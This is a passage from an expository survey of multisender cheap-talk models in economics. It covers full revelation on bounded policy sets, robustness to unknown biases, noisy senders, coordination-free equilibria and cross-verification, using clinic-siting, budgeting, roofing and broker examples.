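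The shape of the feasible set also matters. Suppose a council must choose a clinic site on a round island with a radius of 1 kilometre. Two surveyors know the best site, but each would like the clinic to be closer to their own home. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible on a disc of radius 1 if and only if the biases point in the same direction or neither is longer than 1.

Shorter biases cause no trouble. A line through the centre of the island, at right angles to the line from the centre to the first surveyor's ideal site, meets the coast at two opposite points. Both are at least 1 kilometre from his ideal site, so neither tempts him. They are 2 kilometres apart, and the second surveyor's disc is at most 2 kilometres wide, so they cannot both lie inside it. At least one is outside it, and the council can safely build there.

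Now suppose the first surveyor wants the clinic 1.5 kilometres further west than the council does. If the best site is the island's easternmost point, he prefers every other site to it. So if his colleague reports that point and he reports anything else, the council must build at the easternmost point.

His colleague can take advantage of this. Suppose she wants the clinic 50 metres further north, and the best site is on the coast 50 metres south of the easternmost point. She reports the easternmost point and gets almost exactly what she wants. Unless the two biases point the same way, one large bias is therefore enough to prevent full revelation, even if the other is tiny.

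On a square island whose sides face north, south, east and west, full revelation is possible however large the two biases are, as long as both point into the same quarter of the compass. For example, if one surveyor wants to move the clinic west and the other wants to move it north, the council can build it in the south-east corner whenever their reports contradict each other.

If the biases point into different quarters, full revelation is impossible once either surveyor wants to move the clinic by more than half the length of a side in both compass directions. Suppose each side is 1 kilometre long and the first surveyor wants the clinic 0.6 kilometres west and 0.6 kilometres north of the best site. If the best site is the south-east corner, he prefers every other site to it, so the council can deter him from misreporting only by building in that corner whenever his colleague reports it.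 A colleague who wants the clinic 10 metres east of the best site can then report the corner when the best site is 10 metres west of it, and the council will build where he wants.

### Very large biases

As a bias grows, the edge of its disc flattens until the part within the island is almost a straight line at right angles to the bias. A surveyor with a very large westward bias cares almost entirely about how far west the clinic is, so the worst sites for him are those furthest east.

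Ambrus and Takahashi prove that, for two given directions of bias, full revelation is possible for biases of every length if and only if some feasible policy is the worst for both senders in this sense. (A sentence after the theorem in the published article accidentally reverses this result.) The receiver can use such a policy to punish every contradiction.

Suppose no available site is the worst for both surveyors, and each surveyor reports a site that is the worst possible one for the other. If one of them is honest, the other gains by lying whenever the council builds on a site that is better for the liar than the one honestly reported. Wherever the council builds, it therefore rewards at least one possible lie.

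On the round island, the easternmost point is the worst site for a surveyor who wants to go west, and the southernmost point is the worst for one who wants to go north. Each point on a smooth coast is the worst for only one direction of bias, so the surveyors share a worst site only if they want to go the same way. A corner can be the worst site for a range of directions, but both surveyors' directions must fall within that range. If the square island is turned by 45 degrees, so that its corners point north, east, south and west, the same two surveyors have different worst corners, and full revelation fails when their biases are large enough.

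Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that limits on the state matter more than the number of issues. Two roofers both consider no repair the worst outcome, so they can reveal everything whatever their biases. A roofer and an assessor don't share a worst outcome, so whether they can reveal everything depends on the size of their biases. The same distinction between senders applies with two issues and a bounded set of policies, but the shape of the set determines which directions of bias count as similar.

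Randomizing or talking for longer cannot overcome this limit when biases are very large. Both can help with moderate biases by exposing a liar to a gamble, as the coin toss did for the roofer and the assessor. But a bounded set of policies limits how risky the gamble can be. In the budget triangle, a gamble can add at most 5,000 to a sender's expected loss, above the loss from the gamble's average policy. For a sender with a bias of length 1,000, this reduces the radius of the disc of tempting average policies from 1,000 to about 997.5. The reduction tends to zero as the bias grows.

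### Nearly matching reports

So far, the council could build in a distant corner because two reports differed by a metre. Diagonal continuity rules this out by requiring that nearly matching reports lead to nearly the same action. Small observation errors then do the council little harm, even if nobody expected them.

With this requirement, full revelation becomes impossible on any bounded, two-dimensional set with a smooth boundary unless the senders' biases point the same way. This is true however small the biases are, because of a problem that arises at the edge of the set.

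Suppose one surveyor wants the clinic 100 metres further west and a second wants it 100 metres further north. They report sites a metre apart on the south-east coast of the round island. The first surveyor reports the more south-westerly site and the second reports the more north-easterly one, so either may have lied to get a site they prefer.

A small move could deter both surveyors from lying only if it took the clinic no further west than her report and no further north than his, and every such place is in the sea. At any site on land close to the two reports, a surveyor would benefit from at least one possible lie. The council therefore has to move the clinic past where the surveyors want it. The nearest site that deters both is about 140 metres inland.

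This distance does not shrink as the reports get closer together, so the equilibrium violates diagonal continuity. The distance does shrink as the biases get smaller, to about 14 metres if each surveyor's bias is 10 metres. The problem also arises only on the coast between the southernmost and easternmost points. Elsewhere, the council can deter both surveyors by building slightly further east or south. When the biases are small, the failure is less serious in practice than the theorem may suggest.

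The theorem also rules out a version of Battaglini's method for the round island. Ambrus and Takahashi show that the equilibrium would satisfy diagonal continuity if each surveyor's message changed smoothly with the state and every pair of messages identified a feasible site. So the council cannot avoid contradictions by finding a better pair of questions of this kind.

If both surveyors want to move the decision in the same direction, no jump is necessary, because the council can follow the less extreme report, as the homeowner did with two roofers.

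Even when full revelation fails, the senders can convey some information without drastic punishments. Ambrus and Takahashi construct a diagonally continuous equilibrium that is better for the receiver than babbling, provided the prior meets mild conditions and the biases are not exactly opposite. It remains an equilibrium however large the biases become.

For surveyors who want to go west and north, the construction relies on both liking to move north-west. The council draws a set of nested rings near the middle of the island, and each surveyor says which ring the best site is on. The rings are off-centre, so the average site on a larger ring is further south-east. If the reports differ, the council believes the one naming the larger ring. A surveyor who names too large a ring gets a worse site, and one who names too small a ring changes nothing if the other is honest.

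### Biases of unknown length

Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, whenever full revelation is possible, the receiver can achieve it with small punishments for small deviations, in what they call a robust equilibrium. When the receiver knows the biases, robustness is equivalent to diagonal continuity.

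Their receiver, however, does not know the biases. She knows only the range of directions in which each sender's bias may point, and the bias may be arbitrarily large. They also assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Suppose the council knows that one surveyor wants the clinic further west and the other wants it further north, but not how far. Moving the clinic 140 metres inland is no longer a reliable punishment, because a surveyor with a bias of 500 metres would welcome it. To deter every possible type of surveyor, the council must choose a site no further west than her report and no further north than his. On the south-east coast of the round island no such site exists, so full revelation is impossible.

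On the square island, the council can deter false reports without sending the clinic to a distant corner. It builds at the more easterly and the more southerly of the two reported positions. Suppose one surveyor reports a site 590 metres from the west coast and 300 metres from the south coast, and the other reports one at 600 and 310 metres. The council then builds at 600 and 300 metres. If one surveyor is honest, the other can only move the clinic east or south, which neither surveyor wants.

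Meyer and colleagues call this the *min rule*. It also gives the policymaker a milder way to divide her budget. She asks each analyst for a complete division, takes the lower figure for both education and the military, and spends the rest on healthcare. If the left-wing analyst recommends 45 for education and 50 for the military, and the right-wing analyst recommends 40 and 55, she spends 40 on education, 50 on the military and the remaining 10 on healthcare. The lower figures always fit the budget because each analyst's own recommendation does.

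When the lengths are unknown, the council never needs a distant punishment, because the set of feasible sites is convex. Suppose the council has a safe but distant response to two nearby reports. By convexity, every site in the triangle formed by the two reports and that response is also feasible. Deterrence depends only on the direction of the move, so the council can choose a site in the triangle that is close to the reports and still deters both surveyors.

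The two results are therefore compatible. When biases are short and known, the council can punish by overshooting, and Ambrus and Takahashi show that on a smooth set it sometimes has to. When the length of the biases is unknown, overshooting no longer works, so full revelation is possible only where small punishments are enough. The table compares the islands when one surveyor wants to go west and the other north.

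| Island | Short, known biases | Biases of unknown length |
|---|---|---|
| Round | Full revelation, but only with jumps | No full revelation |
| Square, sides facing the compass points | Full revelation with small punishments | Full revelation with small punishments |
| Square, turned by 45 degrees | Full revelation, but only with jumps | No full revelation |

Meyer and colleagues prove their result for equilibria in which the receiver's response does not depend on which sender sent which report. They show that this restriction rarely matters. With three or more issues, the result also requires the range of possible biases to have finitely many extreme directions. In their counterexample, the biases fill a round cone, and the only safe response to some nearby reports is the tip of the feasible set. Enlarging that set slightly solves the problem.

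They also give a simple test for a coastline when the council knows the directions of the two biases but not their lengths. Full revelation is possible if and only if the direction straight inland does not fall strictly between the two biases at any smooth point on the coast. On the round island, the direction inland from the south-east coast is north-west, which falls between west and north, so full revelation is impossible there.

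This test also works for unbounded land, where there may be no worst site. The same surveyors can reveal everything on a mainland with one straight coast if that coast faces north-east, but not if it faces south-east. If the lengths were known, they could do so on either mainland, because the council would always have room to overshoot.

The council doesn't need to know the exact directions, either. Suppose it knows only that each surveyor wants to go in some direction between due west and due north. On the square island, both report honestly under the min rule, because neither can gain from a move east or south. Battaglini's method would fail here because it requires the exact directions.

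Meyer and colleagues also report that, with two issues and biases of unknown length, if any fully revealing equilibrium is collusion-proof in Battaglini's sense, the equilibrium under the min rule is too. They note that their concept of robustness does not apply to experiments with discrete states, such as the one in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015), which has only four states.

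A little more uncertainty can still prevent full revelation. Suppose a surveyor on the square island might want to go slightly south of west. The range of directions a surveyor might favor then extends to both sides of due west, which is the way inland from the east coast. As a result, for some pairs of reports on that coast, the council has no site that would deter every possible surveyor from lying.

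## Senders who observe the state with error

If either of the homeowner's experts can misread the damage, a mismatch between their reports no longer proves that anyone lied.

### What a mismatch means when experts make mistakes

Suppose the roofer and the assessor each read the exact share with probability p. Otherwise, an expert reads a random number between 0 and 1 and doesn't notice the mistake. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, call this *replacement noise*. If both experts write down what they read, and the slips say 0.6 and 0.5, the homeowner has two main explanations to compare:

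damage of 0.6, and the assessor misread it: p × (1 − p)

damage of 0.5, and the roofer misread it: (1 − p) × p

The two are equally likely. Both men could also be wrong, but if p is 0.99, the chance of that is only half a percent. She therefore does best to replace about 55% of the roof.

When the experts never erred, she could threaten to replace 0.433 or 0.667 of the roof instead. Now that they can err, honest experts occasionally produce every possible pair of reports, so Bayes' rule determines her belief after each pair. Her threats are no longer credible, and the compromise she makes instead rewards lying. If half the roof is damaged, the roofer can write 0.667, while the assessor will almost certainly write 0.5. Her compromise is then to replace about 0.583, which is exactly what the roofer wants.

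Making mistakes rarer doesn't help, because the two explanations remain equally likely. The gentler rule for two roofers also fails, because if she expects both to be honest, she has no reason to trust the lower figure more than the higher one.

Ambrus and Lu point out that a gamble between no work and a whole new roof, like the earlier coin toss, would still deter lies if she could commit to it in advance. With p at 0.99, honest experts would trigger it only about 2% of the time. Without that commitment, she would go back to the compromise.

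Battaglini proved in 2002 that, when the state lies on a line and the senders have opposing biases, no fully revealing equilibrium is the limit of equilibria with replacement noise as mistakes become ever rarer. As Ambrus and Lu state the theorem, it applies when the biases exceed some threshold, and it then holds for a line of any length. The theorem leaves open how close to full revelation the senders can come.

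### Noisy advice on two issues

Battaglini's method for two issues does not rely on punishments, which noise can make non-credible, but it requires the legislature to ignore part of what each member knows. *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (Battaglini 2004) describes a trade-off between how truthful each expert is and how many experts' signals the receiver can combine to reduce noise.

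Suppose the coastal and inland members each observe the right changes in the road and flood budgets with small independent errors. The legislature asks one member for the total and the other for the gap. It would also like the second member's estimate of the total, since averaging two estimates would reduce the error, but she wants a higher total and would exaggerate. If every error has variance σ², the legislature's expected loss is 2σ², twice what it would be if both members reported everything honestly.

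Battaglini concludes that full revelation is never possible with noisy experts. In one equilibrium, however, the outcome approaches the full-information benchmark as the experts' signals become more precise. The loss from incomplete revelation also approaches zero as the number of experts grows, even if each one's signal remains very noisy and all have significant, similar biases.

Ambrus and Lu say the same paper contains a fully revealing equilibrium. The two descriptions probably use different standards, since the legislature can get a truthful answer to each question without learning everything the members know. Ambrus and Lu add that the result requires a *diffuse prior*, which treats all states in an unlimited space as equally likely and is not a true probability distribution.

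A proper prior can give senders a reason to misreport because, when reports are noisy, a report on one issue can affect the legislature's estimate of another. Suppose high totals usually go with wide gaps. If the inland member's report on the gap were exact, the legislature could ignore the coastal member's reported total when estimating the gap. Because her report is noisy, a higher reported total raises the legislature's estimate of the gap. The coastal member wants a wider gap, so he has a reason to exaggerate the total.

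### Two digits instead of two issues

Ambrus and Lu show that two senders can come close to full revelation on a single issue by answering artificial questions. Suppose the right amount for flood defences is again anything from 0 to 100, in millions of dollars, and the members have biases of 3 and −3. If each member has ten messages, the scheme works as follows.

1. Everyone divides the range into 100 intervals of 1 million, numbered 00 to 99.
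2. The coastal member reports the second digit of the interval that contains the right amount.
3. The inland member adds the interval's two digits and reports the last digit of the sum.
4. The legislature subtracts his digit from hers, adding 10 if the result is negative. This gives the first digit.

If the right amount is between 47 and 48, he reports 7. She adds 4 and 7 to get 11, and reports the last digit, 1. The legislature calculates 1 − 7 + 10 = 4, concludes that the right amount is between 47 and 48, and spends 47.5. The table shows the effect of some false reports.

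| Coastal member's digit | Inland member's digit | Interval | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 47 | 47.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 56 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 38 | 38.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 57 | 57.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 37 | 37.5 |

The coastal member would like to spend between 50 and 51 million. If he reports honestly, spending is at most 3.5 million from his ideal, while any other report would put it at least 5.5 million away. The inland member's choices are 10 million apart, so she has no reason to lie either. If she reported the first digit instead of the sum, the coastal member could report 9 instead of 7 and raise spending by only 2 million, which he would like.

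The legislature's expected loss is about 0.08. It would be 97 in the best equilibrium with either member alone, and 9 if the legislature let one of them decide.

Every pair of digits identifies an interval, so the scheme needs no off-path beliefs. It also withstands replacement noise. If each member reads the right amount 99% of the time and otherwise reads a random one, a legislature that hears 7 and 1 is still 98% sure that the interval is 47, and it spends about 47.6 instead of 47.5. Both members strictly prefer honesty when nobody errs, so they still do when errors are rare enough.

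A larger range makes the scheme more precise. If the right amount could be anything up to 1 billion and the biases stayed the same, each member could have 100 messages. The intervals would be 0.1 million long, while a lie would still move spending by at least 9.9 million. Ambrus and Lu prove that with a large enough range and rare enough errors, the action is almost certain to be as close to the state as one likes. This holds even if the biases vary with the state and change direction. If the range is unlimited, the prior must also make extreme states sufficiently unlikely, as a normal distribution does.

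This is consistent with Battaglini's theorem. As the range grows, the intervals shrink and the members' messages change more often. The outcomes approach full revelation, but the strategies do not approach any strategy the members could use in a game without errors.

### Small errors in every reading

Replacement noise is unusual because both senders nearly always read exactly the same number. With *continuous noise*, each sender reads a number close to the state, but the two numbers are almost never equal. The digit scheme then fails near the boundaries between intervals.

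Suppose each member's reading can be off by up to 0.1 million, and the right amount is 48. He may read 47.98 and report 7 while she reads 48.03 and reports 2, the last digit of 4 + 8. The legislature then spends 57.5. If the readings are swapped, he reports 8, she reports 1, and the legislature spends 38.5.

The coastal member dislikes 57.5 less than 38.5, so he prefers to report 7 when his reading is slightly above 48. The inland member has the opposite preference, so she prefers to report 1 for such a reading. When either member shifts, the other has a reason to use the lower interval's digit for even higher readings. As Ambrus and Lu explain, the scheme can break down far from the boundary where the misreporting began.

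They could not determine in general how much information senders can convey with continuous noise and a single round of simultaneous messages. They do have a solution that uses an impartial mediator, to whom both senders report privately. If the two reported readings could have come from the same state, the mediator passes them on to the receiver. Otherwise, the mediator draws a random number from a distribution with tails so heavy that the number's expected distance from the true state is infinite, and sends the receiver an invented pair of readings close to that number.

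In the example, honest readings never differ by more than 0.2. If a member reads 48 but reports 48.05, his colleague may have read 47.82. Their reports would then differ by 0.23, and the mediator would punish them both. Any lie carries some chance of an infinite expected loss, so both senders tell the truth. The receiver learns both readings exactly, however large the errors are.

The receiver carries out this punishment willingly because the mediator hides the contradiction from her. In equilibrium, the mediator never invents readings, so the receiver is right to believe what she hears. But the punishment requires an unlimited range of states and actions. It also requires that the highest and lowest readings a sender thinks his colleague could have both rise with his own reading. Independent errors with fixed limits meet this condition.

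Without a mediator, Ambrus and Lu use two rounds of public messages:

1. The first sender announces where the boundaries between the intervals will be. He places them so that one interval contains exactly those readings that his colleague might have. The second sender says nothing informative.
2. Both senders identify that interval with a version of the digit scheme.

If one sender reads 48.03 and knows that the other's reading is between 47.83 and 48.23, he makes that range one of the intervals, so he is certain that they will both name it. Moving the boundaries slightly would let him shift the receiver's action a little, but the senders might then name different intervals, which would cause a very large error. The receiver therefore learns his reading exactly.

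This method also works on a large bounded range, but for fewer kinds of noise. It covers a case where one sender's reading is a slightly garbled copy of the other's, but not independent errors that are each spread evenly over a fixed range. With such errors, the most extreme differences between the readings are too unlikely to deter small shifts of the boundaries.

### Equilibria that need no coordination

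Lu, who co-wrote that paper, later imposed a stricter test in the 2017 article on coordination-free equilibria. Every player's strategy must remain nearly optimal for all sufficiently small errors, whatever form the players believe the errors take. The test requires only near-optimality because a player may not bother to revise a plan for a tiny gain.

The digit scheme fails this test because both members change their messages at each of its 99 boundaries. When a coastal member reads 48.01, his best message depends on exactly how he thinks his colleague errs. He should report 8 if he thinks her reading is also above 48, but 7 if he thinks it is slightly below.

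Lu proves that, for almost all preferences and priors, every equilibrium that passes the test has the same form as the three-interval equilibrium for the roofer and the assessor, in which only one sender changes his message at each boundary. The other senders have no reason to change theirs with him. Lu calls such equilibria *coordination-free*.

Crawford and Sobel's method for one sender extends to these equilibria. In the uniform-quadratic example, it has three steps:

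1. Choose the order in which the senders change their messages.
2. Call the length of the first interval c. At each boundary, add four times the bias of the sender who changes his message there.
3. Find the c that makes the lengths add up to 1.

If a roofer with a bias of 1/12 and an assessor with a bias of −1/12 change their messages in the order roofer, assessor, roofer, the lengths are

c, c + 1/3, c, c + 1/3.

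The lengths of the four intervals add up to 1 if c is 1/12, so the boundaries are at 1/12, 1/2 and 7/12. The assessor says whether more than half the roof is damaged. The roofer says "middling" if the damaged share is between 1/12 and 7/12, and "extreme" otherwise. The homeowner replaces the following shares.

| | Assessor: "half or less" | Assessor: "more than half" |
|---|---|---|
| Roofer: "extreme" | 1/24 | 19/24 |
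| Roofer: "middling" | 7/24 | 13/24 |

If the damage is close to 1/2, the assessor may misread whether it is above or below 1/2. This error hardly matters to him, because he is almost indifferent between 7/24 and 13/24. The roofer prefers to say "middling" whichever answer the assessor gives, so he doesn't need to guess what the assessor read.

Her expected loss is 0.012, compared with 0.016 in the three-interval equilibrium. Adding a fifth interval, with the assessor making the last change, lowers the loss to 0.011, and no other coordination-free equilibrium for this pair does better. But her expected loss would be only 0.007 if she let either expert decide.

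All three equilibria pass Lu's test if errors are always small. If large errors can also occur, however rarely, Lu shows that every combination of the senders' messages must occur in equilibrium even without errors. Only the four-interval equilibrium meets this condition. In the three-interval equilibrium, the roofer never says "below 2/9" when the assessor says "above 7/9". If a rare large error could produce that pair, the receiver's best response would depend entirely on which errors she thought likely.

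When some combinations of messages should never occur, the calculation gives only candidates for equilibrium. *Online Appendix for Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2016) shows that the receiver may be unable to respond to such a combination in a way that deters every sender from deviating. This can happen when one sender is much more biased than the other. It is less of a problem when there is a sender with a small bias in each direction.

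### Whom to consult

Coordination-free equilibria cannot approach full revelation, no matter how large the range of states is or how many senders there are. If every bias exceeds some fixed size, at least every other interval must be longer than that.

For two opposing senders with biases b₁ and −b₂, Lu finds that the receiver's lowest expected loss approaches

⅔(b₁ + b₂)²

as the range grows, provided that b₁/b₂ is not a rational number. This is at least 8/3 times the squared bias of the less biased sender, so on a very large range the receiver would do better to let that sender decide. (With exactly opposite biases of b and −b, the loss approaches 4b²/3, which is still more than b².) In Ambrus and Lu's equilibria, by contrast, she does better by keeping the decision and consulting both.

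If the receiver consults several senders biased in the same direction, only the least biased one is informative in her best coordination-free equilibrium. If she can choose two senders from a pool with biases in both directions, she should generally pick the least biased one on each side when the range is large. Adding more biased senders helps only modestly. With just these two, the longest interval need not exceed 4(b₁ + b₂), which is at most twice the corresponding bound with any number of such senders added.

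On a smaller range, a less biased sender can occasionally be slightly worse. With biases of 0.075 and −0.0525, Lu finds an equilibrium with five intervals and an expected loss of 0.008321. If the second bias shrinks to −0.05, the shortest interval disappears and the lowest possible loss rises to 0.008333.

### Why the two results differ

The two papers require equilibria to withstand different errors. Lu notes that if replacement noise were the only kind, the digit scheme would survive even if the senders held different beliefs about the noise. Each sender can then be almost certain that the other has observed exactly the same number, so both can change their messages at the same point. Lu allows for errors that remove this certainty near a boundary.

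Nothing about the state makes 48 a natural place for the members to change their digits, and 48.1 would work just as well if both used it. Ambrus and Lu accept that their questions are artificial and think the construction is more useful as advice to a policymaker who can propose a procedure but cannot commit to her later decisions. She could announce the boundaries, but this would not tell the members which side of a boundary their colleague's reading was on. The mediator and the second round of messages address this problem, and Lu's theorem does not rule them out because it covers only a single round of direct messages.

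Lu's test is demanding because the original strategies must survive every small error. Lu also considers a weaker version that lets players adjust their strategies slightly. The main results still hold if players may disagree about the form of the errors, but Lu does not know whether they all hold if everyone shares the same beliefs.

A test of this kind would also exclude much less if there were two issues, because the boundaries between messages would then be curves on a plane. Where one sender's curve crosses the other's, all four combinations of their messages occur nearby, so each sender's message can remain nearly optimal even if he is unsure which message the other will send.

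The more relevant result depends on the kind of error advisers make. Two committee members who copy the same figure from an engineer's report will have identical numbers except for an occasional copying mistake, and could use the digit scheme if their biases were small enough. Two experts who measure a roof separately will rarely get exactly the same number, so Lu's intervals are the safer prediction if they report simultaneously.

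## Senders who choose what to learn

Advisers often decide what to find out. Two doctors, for example, can read the same laboratory results or order separate tests. If they read the same results, honest reports always match, so a mismatch proves that someone lied. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2024) show in *Cross-verification and persuasive cheap talk* that two advisers with the same interests can gain by making themselves easy to check in this way. They study how much the senders can gain, while most research on cheap talk is about how much the receiver can learn.

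### What a sender would gain from being bound to the truth

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full outcome.

His investigation is an *experiment*, a procedure that produces each possible result with a known probability in each state. The judge's *posterior belief* is the probability she assigns to guilt after learning the result.

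If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates three out of every seven innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then raises the probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, so she convicts. Any other result proves innocence. She convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

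Her posterior beliefs must average to her prior, and here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction, so every set of posteriors that averages to the prior results from some experiment.

A sender's *commitment payoff* is the most he could expect if he chose the experiment and had to report its result truthfully. We can find it by plotting his expected payoff against the receiver's belief, assuming that she takes her best action at each belief and breaks ties in his favour. An experiment with two results corresponds to two points on this graph, and his expected payoff from it is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. His commitment payoff at each prior is the height of the graph's upper envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that nowhere falls below the graph.

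The prosecutor's graph is at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. The best line rises from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

Without the legal obligation, he would report incriminating evidence whatever he had found, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, for almost all preferences, a single informed sender gains from having to report truthfully exactly when his best experiment involves chance, as this one does for innocent defendants.

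### A second sender instead of a promise

In a 2021 version of their paper, Atakan and colleagues study a game with three stages:

1. Two senders with identical preferences each choose an experiment, and everyone sees the choices.
2. Each sender privately observes his result and sends the receiver a private message.
3. The receiver acts.

The theorem is that, even though the senders are free to lie, some equilibrium gives both of them their commitment payoff. This holds whatever the players' payoffs are, as long as there are finitely many states and actions.

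In this equilibrium, both senders choose the experiment that would be best if they had to tell the truth. They observe the same result and report it. If one lies, their messages contradict each other, and the receiver responds with a punishment action. She doesn't know who lied, so she doesn't know which result they observed.

For example, two prosecutors could rely on the same forensic test, and the judge could acquit whenever their accounts differ. If the test clears the defendant, a prosecutor who claims otherwise still gets an acquittal. If the test incriminates the defendant, a prosecutor who denies it loses the conviction. Both can therefore report honestly, and they obtain convictions 60% of the time.

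Neither prosecutor would gain by choosing a different test. Whatever the two learned and said, the judge's beliefs would still average to 0.3 and she would still do what was best for her, so no equilibrium that followed could give the prosecutors more than their commitment payoff.

Sobel's (2013) survey *Giving and Receiving Advice* discusses how comparing reports can ensure honesty if an arbitrarily harsh punishment is available. If the receiver had an action that every sender dreaded in every state, she could threaten to take it whenever the reports contradicted each other, and so learn whatever both senders knew. Atakan and colleagues don't assume such a threat, so their receiver must find a credible punishment among her ordinary actions.

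The judge can easily find a punishment because prosecutors always dislike acquittals. In other settings, an action that hurts a liar who saw one result would please a liar who saw another.

### An investor and two brokers

Atakan and colleagues illustrate the harder case with two states, a prior of 0.45 and four actions. The following story fits their example.

An investor owns three shares of a company and has enough cash for two more. The price will soon either rise by $30 or fall by $20, and she thinks the probability of a rise is 0.45. She can sell all three shares, sell one, buy one or buy two. Orders for one share have no fee, and larger orders have a $10 fee.

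Two brokers from the same firm advise her. The firm takes the other side of her trades, so it gains whatever she loses on them. The stock exchange also pays the firm $8 for each larger order. Both brokers want to maximize the firm's expected profit, and she wants to maximize her own.

She does best to sell three shares if the probability of a rise is below 0.3, sell one if it is between 0.3 and 0.4, buy one if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and buy two if it is above 0.6. Without advice she buys one share. Her expected gain is $2.50, which is also the firm's expected loss.

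A single broker could tell her nothing useful, whatever he chose to learn, because the likelier a rise is, the more he wants her to sell and the more she wants to buy. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) study a single sender who publicly chooses an experiment and then reports whatever he likes. They find that the prospects for informative advice depend more on how each side's payoffs change with the state than on whether the two sides rank the actions alike.

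If the brokers had to be honest, they would commission research with two equally likely results. A gloomy result would lower the probability of a price rise to 0.3, and a hopeful one would raise it to 0.6. The result is gloomy about 64% of the time when the price is going to fall, and hopeful about 67% of the time when it is going to rise. At 0.3 the investor is indifferent between selling one share and selling three, and at 0.6 she is indifferent between buying one and buying two. In equilibrium she places the larger order in both cases.

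The table gives the firm's expected profit in dollars.

| Investor's order | After gloomy research (0.3) | After hopeful research (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell three | 3 | 48 |
| Sell one | −5 | 10 |
| Buy one | 5 | −10 |
| Buy two | 28 | −2 |
| Sell one with probability 0.3, otherwise buy one | 2 | −4 |

Honesty gives the firm $3 after gloomy research and −$2 after hopeful research, for an average of $0.50. This average is the firm's commitment payoff, $3 more than it gets if she receives no advice.

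Suppose both brokers read the research and then contradict each other. To deter lying, the investor's response must give the firm at most $3 if the research was gloomy and at most −$2 if it was hopeful. None of the four orders meets both conditions. Selling one share would reward a lie about hopeful research, and buying one would reward a lie about gloomy research. But if she sells one share with probability 0.3 and buys one otherwise, the firm gets $2 on average if the research was gloomy and −$4 if it was hopeful, so neither lie is worthwhile.

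She is willing to randomize this way only if she is indifferent between selling one share and buying one. After a contradiction, she must therefore believe that the probability of a rise is exactly 0.4, so she must think gloomy research is twice as likely as hopeful research. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief, but it is unnatural because the two results were equally likely at the start and nothing about the disagreement favours the gloomy one. The punishment also works only if she sells with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and because she is indifferent, she has no reason to choose a probability in that range.

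### Why the brokers cannot report the whole truth

Suppose the brokers instead found out for certain whether the price would rise or fall. If they told her honestly, she would sell all three shares when it was going to fall and buy two when it was going to rise. In each case, her best order would be the worst one for the firm, which would lose $42.

A broker who knows that the price will fall would therefore welcome any order except a sale of three shares. But she cannot sell three after every contradiction, because the firm would earn $108 if the price was going to rise. No response deters both lies, so the brokers would not report honestly.

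The brokers can thus be honest about vague research but not about the exact truth. Atakan and colleagues stress that a suitable punishment is certain to exist only for the experiment the senders would choose if they had to be honest. Arieli (2024) shows in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* that even when there is only one sender, giving him less than full information sometimes raises both his payoff and the receiver's.

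### Why a punishment exists for the senders' best experiment

The reason is easiest to see when the experiment has two results. After a contradiction, the receiver can hold any belief between the two posteriors. Each such belief corresponds to a pair of weights on the two results. For example, a belief of 0.4 puts two thirds of the weight on the gloomy result and one third on the hopeful one.

The senders' average payoff from the receiver's best action at one of these beliefs, calculated with the same weights, cannot exceed their average payoff from honesty. If it did, the senders could have gained from an experiment that sometimes left her with exactly that belief, so their original experiment would not have been the best one. Her action therefore cannot reward lying after both results.

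If she is certain that the result was gloomy, her best action does not reward a liar who saw a gloomy result, since he could have got an action at least as good by being honest. Likewise, if she is certain that the result was hopeful, her best action does not reward a liar who saw a hopeful result. As her belief moves from one posterior to the other, she reaches either a belief at which some best action rewards neither liar, or a belief at which she is indifferent between an action that rewards only one kind of liar and an action that rewards only the other.

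In the second case she can mix the two actions so that one kind of liar neither gains nor loses. The weighted average gain from lying is never positive, so the other kind cannot gain either.

The investor reaches such a point at 0.4. Compared with reporting honestly, selling one share costs the firm $8 after gloomy research and gains it $12 after hopeful research. Buying one share gains it $2 after gloomy research and costs it $8 after hopeful research. With a weight of two thirds on gloomy research and one third on hopeful research, either order leaves the firm $1.33 worse off on average. Mixing the two orders spreads this loss so that the firm is worse off after both results.

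Experiments with more results require a longer proof. Atakan and colleagues use linear programming and a fixed-point theorem to show that a single response can deter lying after every result. The belief behind this response may put weight on results that neither sender reported. If the senders can choose only from a finite list of experiments that includes their best one, the receiver can instead tailor her response to each pair of reports and consider only the two reported results. The outcome is then also a sequential equilibrium, which restricts off-path beliefs more tightly.

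### What the receiver gains

The investor also benefits from the brokers' research. She expects to gain $5 after a gloomy result and $10 after a hopeful one, so her average is $7.50 instead of $2.50. Together, she and the firm gain the $8 that the exchange pays for a larger order.

The judge gains nothing when the prosecutors persuade her to convict 60% of defendants. Half of those she convicts are innocent, and she is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

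In a second example from Atakan and colleagues, the receiver can do better in a different equilibrium. The prior is again 0.45, but there are only three actions. Suppose another investor owns two shares and can afford one more. Every order costs her $10, and the exchange pays the firm $12 per order. The possible price changes are the same as before. She does best to sell both shares if the probability of a rise is below 0.3, buy one if it is above 0.6, and do nothing in between.

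| Research | Investor's expected gain | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Posteriors of 0.3 and 0.6 | $0 | $12 |
| Posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8 | $10 | $2 |

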